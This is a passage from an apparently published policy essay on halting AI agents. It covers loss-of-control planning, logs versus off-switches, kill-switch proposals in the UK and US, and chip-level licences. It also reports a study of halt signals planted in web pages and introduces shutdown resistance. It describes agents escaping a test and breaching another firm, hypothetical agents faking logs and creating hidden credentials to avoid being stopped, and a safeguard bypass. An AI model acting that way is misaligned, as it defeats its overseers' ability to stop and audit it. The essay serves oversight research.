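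The timing also differs, which makes the case for records stronger than the comparison suggests. Investigators open a flight recorder too late to help the passengers, but the freight company reads its log while the container is still in the yard, so it can still act on what it finds.

### Planning for a loss of control

Early access to records matters most when people lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer reliably direct, change or stop it. The freight company can ring its haulier, but officials facing a system that has spread across several companies would have to find it first, and they would need a plan that specified when to start looking.

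*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing these incidents and had not agreed on the best warning signs. Industry safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, well-defined escalation procedures and regular exercises. It also asks governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents.

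Even defining loss of control has proved difficult. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that writers on AI use the term for different ranges of outcomes. It then looked for a definition that officials could act on in defence, aviation and nuclear power, but found none there either. It finally built its own classification from two documents that had gone through wide consultation, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report*. Both studies came out before the incidents of summer 2026. If Congress passed H.R. 9917, the bill's list of covered incidents would set one legal threshold in the United States.

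Records would help responders choose between very different plans. If a system is out of control by accident, an automatic cut-off may be enough. If it is working against the people trying to contain it, a single cut-off may only lead it to change tactics, and responders need a series of stronger measures ready. For example, if an agent has copied its credentials to an outside server, the cause may be a faulty backup script, or the agent may have just read a message about its own shutdown. A log of calls would show the same entry in both cases, but a record of the agent's inputs would let responders tell them apart within minutes.

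They would not help with everything. Sienicki and Sienicki name six factors that affect whether people can intervene in a dangerous process:

- whether they can locate it
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether anyone has the authority to act
- whether they can isolate its components
- how heavily important services depend on it
- whether independent backups exist

They offer the list as a guide and don't weight its items. Good records improve the first two directly and may help with the fourth. But records can't give an official the power to issue an order, or a hospital a second way to dispense drugs. And if a system has already gained so many resources that nobody can contain it, even a perfect account of its first hour won't restore control. Somani and colleagues raise that possibility as a reason to prepare rapid and flexible containment. Limiting beforehand what a system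 can reach would help for the same reason.

### Whether records come too late

A supporter of off-switches could reply that a stop prevents harm, while a log only describes harm that has already happened. This is correct at 15:30 in the freight example, when each minute the company hesitates allows about 27 more tool calls, none of which logging would prevent. Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that a simple off-switch is sufficient, but they agree that intervention need not wait for a full explanation.

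The reply is weaker by 15:31 because some of the harm is still to come. The container leaves at 18:00, and a thief could use one of the three new credentials at any time. The company also has to decide what to do about the next day's run and about other agents that read the same kind of document. A record of what has already happened lets people prevent further harm.

Another of Perez's proposals would give them more time to use it. He suggests that the law require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, so that a payment waits before it settles, a deletion remains recoverable and a message is held before it is sent. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. A delay and a log work better together than separately. If the freight company had held all 360 changes for four hours, they would all still have been reversible at 15:30, but without the inputs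 the staff would have had no quick way to pick out the 74.

The reply still holds where one irreversible action, such as publishing a customer database, does most of the damage, because the company could then use a log only to work out whom to warn. Records are also not always the best thing to buy first. If the freight company had issued credentials only for the 11 systems the agent used, the search without a log would have taken 66 hours instead of 240, close to the 60 hours possible with the list of calls. Narrower credentials would also have limited what the thief could reach, which no log can do. But the company still wouldn't have known about the planted document, and would have had no better basis for deciding whether to switch the agent on again.

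## The case that a stop can be useless, harmful or abused

Some critics question the assumption, shared by people who want off-switches and people who want better records, that a stop does some good. In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposed legal power to halt AI systems in an emergency, arguing that a stop in Britain would achieve little. Other critics worry that a stop would hurt people who depend on the system, or that officials would order one by mistake or for the wrong reasons.

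### A British switch for models built abroad

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the proposal as an addition to a cybersecurity bill, and eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. The text, Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that give a Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system that a data centre runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

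- an important computer network has suffered a security or operational compromise
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life

Sobel's clause would also require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent a repeat before reopening. The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States does not include this last requirement.

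MPs debated the clause on 16 June. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, replied on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". The BBC also reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), that Parliament could still pass the proposal but was unlikely to do so without the government's support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that a British off-switch would do little to protect people, who would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences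 created in the US".

The Cabinet Office is right about development abroad, but Sobel's clause is about damage to networks that Britain relies on. If an agent running in a London data centre starts corrupting the records of several hospitals, halting it protects those hospitals even if the same model keeps running in Ohio. But if the agent is attacking from Ohio, a British minister has no practical way to enforce an order there. Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. By the same reasoning, the power in his clause would be weakest against a system running abroad.

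Kokotajlo was talking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A stop in one country may well be futile against that danger, and a ban in one country might be too. Sobel has also introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government called it the wrong approach. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill is meant as a first step towards international rules. The government was still considering narrower measures on national security.

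On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement, urging nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). A country could hardly honour that principle without a way to halt systems on its own territory. Futility is therefore a good reason for Britain not to rely on its own off-switch, but a weaker reason not to have one.

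The objection is also weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers are. When the American government issued an order against two of Anthropic's models in June, British users lost access along with everyone else. Four days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the order as a warning about Britain's dependence on American suppliers. The most effective off-switch for many of the models Britons use is in another country, outside British ministers' control.

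### What a sudden halt can break

A stop that works can still do damage. In some chemical reactors, the ingredients give off heat as they react, so pumps circulate cold water and a stirrer spreads the heat evenly. Cutting power to the whole plant stops the pumps and the stirrer, but the chemicals already in the reactor keep reacting. The temperature and pressure can then rise until the vessel bursts. To avoid this, operators first stop adding chemicals. They keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has died down, safely release any remaining pressure, and only then turn off the power.

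Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and contrasts it with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. Pressing that button is generally safe, though the sudden halt can injure riders. A process plant can't let every passer-by shut it down, because the more dangerous a stop is, the more the person ordering it needs to know.

AI systems can resemble the plant when people depend on them. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to turn doctors' prescriptions into pharmacy orders, and someone halts it at 03:00, three hours before 600 patients are due their medicine. Entering one patient's orders by hand takes two minutes, so entering them all takes 20 hours of work. Ten trained staff would finish by 05:00, and nobody would miss a dose. With only three, the work would last until 09:40, and 330 patients would get their medicine late.

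Halting the agent may still be right, for instance if it has begun to order the wrong doses, but how much harm the halt does depends largely on what the hospital arranged beforehand. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a mandatory shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Perez likewise wants fallbacks that don't rely on AI.

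Shutting down a data centre under Sobel's clause could cause large-scale disruption to essential services, which is one of the catastrophic risks that the power is supposed to prevent. A data centre usually runs many services besides AI, and Sobel quoted the government's own view that such centres "underpin almost all economic activity". The minister could choose to halt only the AI system, but the clause doesn't require the minister to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm from the AI system. The compulsory exercises would at least give operators a chance to find out which other services a shutdown would stop.

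Supporters of an off-switch can fairly answer that these problems call for a better stop. Chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems because engineers worked out the right sequence of steps in advance, and a hospital could do the same. It might keep its agent running for two hours, with a pharmacist approving each order, while staff prepared to take over.

The comparison is less reassuring if the system is working against its operators, because a capable agent, unlike chemicals, might change its behaviour in response to a shutdown. A slow, orderly stop protects the patients but gives such an agent two more hours to act. A fast stop denies it that time but puts the patients at risk, and whoever gives the order may not know whether the system is working against them.

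### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest thing to a real test of a government stop came in June 2026, although no system was out of control at the time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government.

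Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive suspended access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

An order aimed at some of Anthropic's users stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available as a fallback. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, says that developers now need to consider whether to build controls that check nationality. Such controls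 would make a similar order narrower, but users would lose some privacy.

The government disclosed very little evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the national-security concern. Officials had described a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. This essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

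The company objected on several grounds:

- The bypass was narrow, and nobody had shown the company that it had led to harm.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.
- No developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques, so the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases.
- The order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people without a fair or open procedure.

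Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The second objection is a company's version of the British government's futility argument. If a dozen models can do the same thing, withdrawing one protects nobody. The government might have answered that Fable 5 was a special case because it was Mythos 5 behind a set of filters. A bypass that looked minor could have been the first sign that the public could reach abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Anthropic said none of the findings it had seen gave anyone such abilities.

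Outsiders can't settle this dispute. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Much of the public account comes from the company that received it, which had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. Perez notes that an executive order on advanced AI, signed a week before the directive, gave no legal basis for it and does not say who may order a halt to a deployment.

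The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Fable 5, with its new classifier, returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez considers this conditional, step-by-step return one of the more useful features of the episode, because existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of return.

The episode suggests that a large company can obey a stop order within hours, at least when it runs the models itself and does not want to break the law to keep them running. It also suggests that stopping is much quicker than agreeing on when to restart.

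### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

Frazier and Klaassen criticise lawmakers for leaving it unclear who may use an off-switch and when. They also cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Legislators under pressure from such public alarm may well create a shutdown power before settling its limits.

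Perez divides the problem into four parts: what people can technically interrupt, who has authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. In June, the government had the authority and Anthropic had most of the technical knowledge, but no published procedure required either to persuade the other before the models went offline.

Sobel's clause answers some of these questions better than the June directive did.

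| | June directive | Sobel's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | US Commerce Department | A Secretary of State |
| What it covers | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Data centres, or AI systems they run |
| Grounds | "National security authorities", with no details in the letter | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
| Public explanation | The order remains unpublished | Report to Parliament within seven days, followed if possible by a debate |
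| Restart | By stages, after a new classifier | After an incident report and measures against a repeat |

Under Sobel's clause, a minister could hardly have stopped Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic describes, because nobody had yet compromised a network. Written grounds like these are the best reply to the fear of abuse, because a court or parliament can check an order against them.

Sobel's wording is still loose in places. It covers compromises that involve AI by "non-autonomous means", so a minister might be able to use it when human criminals had only used a chatbot to plan an attack. If a minister believes an operator "may be about to" break the rules, the regulations could allow officials to close its premises. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the action and award compensation. But the clause provides this right only for enforcement action, so a company would have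 to challenge the original shutdown order through the ordinary courts.

Honest officials will sometimes get the decision wrong, and a rough calculation shows why they may disagree about how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the chance that a system causes a disaster if it keeps running, *H* the cost of that disaster, *f* the share of the cost that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of the stop itself. A stop is then worth ordering when

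*p* × *f* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the disaster would cost $1 billion, and the stop would cost $40 million and prevent all the harm. The stop is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is above 4%. If rival models could do most of the same damage, so that the stop would prevent only a tenth of it, the chance must be above 40%. If the stop would prevent all the harm but cost only $10 million because customers have good backups, the chance need only be above 1%. Anthropic and the government could therefore have agreed on the chance that someone would misuse the bypass and still disagreed about the order, because Anthropic thought a stop would prevent very little.

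The calculation does not protect against somebody who wants to halt a system for other reasons. A government might use the power to punish a company, or a hostile state might gain control of the switch. MPs raised a version of the second danger in the Commons debate on 16 June, when one said that Norway and Denmark had discovered off-switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have disabled their public transport. An off-switch for a widely used AI model would be an even more attractive target. Its designers would need to protect it against misuse while keeping it quick enough for an emergency, and each extra approval they required to prevent misuse would slow an emergency stop.

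### Acting before there is anything to stop

Some people would rather act earlier, since an off-switch and a log are used only after a system has started to go wrong. The simplest early measure is to give the system narrow permissions, which limit it even when nobody is watching.

Others want to slow the development of the most capable systems. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Perez reports that they called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed evaluators embedded in AI companies and coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable.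 The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day.

A slower pace would give people more time to find dangerous behaviour before release and to build switches and records that work. It would also avoid the hospital's problem, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased model. But a pause in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international capacity. Somebody would still have to decide when to slow down and on what evidence, so the same disputes over authority would arise earlier.

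Events in 2026 also show the limits of prevention. Anthropic says that it, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The government acted on a reported bypass three days after the launch. Anthropic had expected testers to miss some bypasses, so it also monitored for attacks and required customers' data to be kept for 30 days to help it study the attacks. The Hugging Face breach in July is a stronger reason for caution about relying on testing, because it began in a test.

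Perez concludes that calls for a slower pace do not remove the need for a law on stopping. He argues that people should treat failure as normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, whatever the pace of development. Neither Amodei's proposals nor the employees' settle how to halt a system that is already running. Prevention can reduce how often a stop is needed, and narrow permissions can make it less urgent, but a developer that invests only in prevention has no plan for failures its tests miss.

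People who would rely mainly on an off-switch, people who insist on records and people who doubt the value of a stop disagree partly about facts. They disagree about whether a stop can reach everything a system is running on, whether a capable system will let people stop it, and whether anyone will recognise the danger in time and act. They also disagree about what people still did not know when they stopped real incidents, and whether those people could trust the records they turned to. The other disputed facts are what the law already requires of companies and whether those requirements change what anyone does.

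## Whether a stop can reach everything the system is running on

In the freight example, one employee halted the agent with one action, but a real agent may depend on several firms' equipment. A developer runs the model, a cloud provider rents out the server for the program, other companies own the software that the agent logs in to, and a data centre houses the chips and buys power from a utility. Each of them can stop only its own part. How far a stop reaches therefore depends on which part people stop, and on whether the firm that controls that part knows the agent is using it.

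### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent. Something can carry on after a halt at any one of them.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Ends new text and new tool requests | Requests the model has already made |
| Interfaces to tools | The firm using the agent | Closes a tool or an account | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route |
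| The program's server | That firm or its cloud provider | Ends the program on that machine | A new copy of the program elsewhere, and the model, which still answers its other users |
| The model's servers | Model developer | Stops the model answering requests | The program, with its earlier tool calls still under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who may acquire a chip and not how it runs |
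| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Turns off the local machines | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

Suppose the freight company runs its program on a rented server and pays a developer for access to the model. The company can close the agent's accounts without asking anyone. But if it revokes only the email key, the agent can still send messages through the booking system, so the company has to revoke the keys to all 40 systems and the three new credentials.

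Salesforce sells a product called Agent Kill Switch for stopping AI agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. That assurance is unlikely to cover credentials the product doesn't manage, such as a key the agent has copied from someone else's server.

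Cutting off the model is simpler, because the agent needs it for every new decision. Without it, the program soon has nothing left to carry out, however many accounts it can still use. But ordinary software doesn't need a model, so if the agent has written a script that copies a customer database every hour, the script will keep running after the developer has closed the company's account. Shutting down the program's server would end the script if it runs there, but many cloud services restart a failed program automatically, so somebody would have to turn that feature off too.

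A halt can also be narrow or broad at each level. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of disconnecting a single chip or an entire data centre, and they note that the firm with technical control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. Different incidents call for different measures, so responders have to know where an incident comes from before choosing one, and the narrowest measures require the most exact knowledge. Responders who know only which building an agent is running in have to disconnect the whole building, including every other customer's services.

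In the July incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez notes that closing this channel would have been another way to intervene. It would have separated the agents without halting any of them. The channel was not among the six places on the list, so an emergency plan that covered only those six would have missed it.

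Perez found no law, standard or company policy that provides for a halt at several places at once.

### Halting a developer's own jobs

A stop reaches furthest when one company owns everything the system runs on. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for halting jobs on its research computers, such as training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

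凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works. OpenAI's monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the servers keep temporary copies of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

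If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers reject any request that depends on it until it is working again. An intruder therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the switch. But a fault in Control Room also interrupts harmless research, a disruption that a laboratory can accept more easily than a hospital could.

At about 27 tool calls a minute, the freight agent could make about 16 more calls in 35 seconds. That is far fewer than the 2,400 it had already made, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or software decides to stop the job.

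Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to its other research. Its public services have separate shutdown arrangements. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring software detects the model reaching the internet. The company published these measures on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the Hugging Face breach had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

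If a model runs only on OpenAI's servers, this kind of halt can block its output there and leave the agent without new decisions to carry out, whichever company's network it has entered. But someone must first trace the intruder to the job running it. In July, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, so Hugging Face could not have known whom to ask for a halt. The method also fails if someone has copied the model's weights to other machines, because blocking output on OpenAI's servers does not affect a copy running elsewhere.

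### Agents without a known owner

A company that finds an unknown agent in its network can still lock it out, as Hugging Face did. This protects the company, but the agent can try somewhere else. Stopping it everywhere requires help from firms that may not know one another and may see no reason to hurry.

Perez compares this with the response to Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register website names. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because people would have quit. Perez considers voluntary cooperation even less dependable for AI, whose governance is fragmented between countries.

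Open-weight models make the problem harder, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of two of the six places. It can't halt the output of a copy that someone else is running, and it doesn't own the servers that copy runs on. Removing the model from the website that distributes it prevents new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. None of the instruments in Perez's survey is addressed to those websites.

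Anyone who downloads a model can also change it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) ran an experiment on halting agents with a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 whose safety training someone else had already removed. They picked the most popular version of its kind on Hugging Face.

An open-weight agent still needs a server, chips, electricity and accounts, and the people who control those can halt it. If a known firm is running the copy, a phone call may be enough. Stopping it is hardest when the operator is hiding or doesn't know anything is wrong, because someone then has to find the machine. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the machines that could host an agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the ones that trained it.

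### Cutting the electricity

People often propose pulling the plug on an AI system as a last resort. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly.

The study places this measure last on a ladder of six, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

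1. The developer, or the firm using the system, detects the problem.
2. The developer or a cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility from the internet.
6. A utility, a grid operator or the government disconnects it from the electricity grid.

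Perez's six places do not include compelled disconnection from the internet. This would be hard to carry out because officials would have to reach many private companies, and a single overlooked connection could defeat the effort. The study describes the available legal powers as ill-suited, untested or both.

The study's scenario shows how the earlier steps could fail. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented equipment in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.

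Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't stop it, because it has created more under the firm's billing account and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted model or the equipment. The firm's own monitoring shows nothing, because the agent sends it false logs.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable equipment. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilisation. At the other extreme, cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. They say some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Their case for cutting the power therefore applies only to dangers between these two extremes.

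Even there, the study finds five ways an order could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, the data centre's backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Backup power may be the most awkward of these, because data centres install it to keep running without the grid. It kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. To halt the agent, officials would also need the operator to turn off the backup supply. But an operator willing to do that could switch off only the agent's servers, without disrupting its other customers. Cutting the grid connection is therefore least useful when the operator refuses to help, which is when officials would most want it.

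Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order to the data centre's operator, which would take time. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

The criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in a year, so the mid-sized firm in the scenario would probably fall outside it. It would probably cover the developer, but the developer has no technical means of halting the firm's copy. Sobel's proposed clause in Britain fits the scenario better, because a minister could order the data centre to shut down, and its operator would already have had to install the equipment to do so.

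### Off-switches built into chips

Some researchers would put the off-switch inside the chips that run AI models, so that officials wouldn't need to find the building that houses them. An "off" signal could not reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

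Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would perform some simple task that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Permission would work as follows:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
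3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on.
4. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task.

To get round this, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

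For the scheme to work, chip makers would have to build the circuits into new generations of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says this would probably take regulation or a treaty. Axios reports that a similar proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, would require countries to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip contained the mechanism. Inspectors would have to check the chip designs and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for secret changes.

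The authoriser's signing keys would need very careful protection, because anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. He leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement.

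Chips already in use would not have the blocks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that would instead put the licence check in firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Petrie estimated that some existing chips could support this within a year. But someone with physical access to a chip could defeat the check, and people hiding chips from the authorities would have that access.

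A chip-level switch may also be slow. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not disable chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. If the authoriser decided to stop renewing just after issuing a three-day licence, an agent working at the freight agent's pace could make about 115,000 more tool calls before the chip stopped. Because a licence allows a set number of operations rather than hours, a chip that did less work than expected would run even longer. Shorter licences would stop the chip sooner, but more network faults would cause shutdowns.

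These designs mainly address the theft and smuggling of chips, for which speed matters less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for chips sent to countries where thieves or smugglers might divert them, and notes that an expired licence could slow a chip down without stopping it completely. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

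The agent in the Brown study would probably be running on far fewer chips, in a data centre entitled to use them. The licences would keep renewing until someone discovered the agent and worked out which chips it was using. By then, the data centre's operator could turn those chips off faster than the authoriser could. A licence would help most if the operator refused, because without a renewal the chips would eventually stop, even if the operator had backup power.

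### Signals that an agent might obey

People who control none of these places can still put something in the agent's path to make it stop. Lee and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's personal details, on websites set up for the test. The second page each agent opened contained a signal written to make the agent halt. The researchers compared four kinds of signal on five models, including the altered Qwen3.5.

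Excluding runs in which the agent refused the task before seeing the signal, the two most effective signals each halted a little under half of the runs before any harmful action. A plain legal notice halted about 23%, and the remaining signal about 4%. The average also varied by model, from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma4. When the researchers told an agent beforehand to ignore such signals, the best signal worked only about 16% of the time. A real attacker could easily give the same instruction.

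The signals also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 legitimate tasks without a signal, 22% with the most effective signal, and less than 2% with two of the others. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting this disruption by placing signals only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms. A bank might accept signals there, but a shop that wants customers' agents to buy things probably wouldn't.

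Results on the open web would be worse than these, because the experiment guaranteed that every agent that reached the second page would see the signal. A real agent might never visit the page, or might process it in a way that omits the signal. Even after a successful halt, the attacker still has the program and the model and can start again.

The signals also conflict with ordinary security, because they rely on the same weakness as the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant: a model may follow instructions in the material it reads. Developers are trying to remove this weakness, and success would probably make the signals less effective. Lee and colleagues see the signals as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do. For now, a website owner can use the signals to turn away some unwanted agents without knowing who sent those agents, but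 can't rely on the signals to stop a determined attacker.

### Timing a stop across several firms

Much of the disagreement about reach is over how quickly firms could find and halt an agent together. OpenAI's 35-second figure applies to one company's control over its own jobs. Firms could measure the joint response time with a drill in which they have to identify the agent's owner and persuade one another to act.

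For example, the organisers could release a harmless test agent that used one company's model, another's servers and a third's software. A fourth company would report suspicious activity without knowing whose agent it was. The organisers would record when somebody identified the owner, when each firm acted, how many tool calls the agent made in the meantime, and whether anything was still running the next day. They could repeat the drill at night, with one firm unreachable, or with an open-weight model that its developer could not shut down.

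The drill should include some false orders. Perez warns that giving more people the power to stop a system creates more opportunities to impersonate one of them. A firm that halted its customers' agents for any caller who sounded official would do well on a test of speed but still be dangerous.

Separate proposals already contain the elements of such a drill. Sobel's clause would require data centres to hold emergency exercises, and Somani and colleagues recommended regular exercises for governments and developers. Perez wants a common plan to bind, in advance, every firm whose help a stop requires, and participants could test that plan in the drill.

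Drills would reveal less about an operator who is hiding, because all the participants would have agreed to take part. But if firms could repeatedly trace and halt an unfamiliar agent within minutes, critics would have a much weaker case that a stop can't reach everything, at least for models that companies run on their own servers. If tracing the agent took four days, as it did in July, shortening OpenAI's 35 seconds would make little difference, and the firms would gain more by working on how to identify whose agent it was.

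## Whether a capable system will let itself be stopped

A drill with a harmless test agent would show how fast firms can act together, but not how a capable system behaves when being stopped would keep it from finishing its task. Shutdown resistance means that a system prevents, delays or evades its own shutdown. Researchers predicted it from theory years before they could test for it, and have since seen some of it in experiments.

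### Why a goal can lead to resistance

A capable system may resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death or instinct to survive. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen, no coffee arrives, so a robot that is good at finding ways to get coffee may keep people away from its off-switch. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to other goals, such as paying invoices or curing a disease.

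Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, limits the worry to systems that understand to some degree that people can stop them and have the means to interfere. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has neither, so people alone decide whether it stops. An agent with credentials for 40 systems and a broad knowledge of computing may have both. When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

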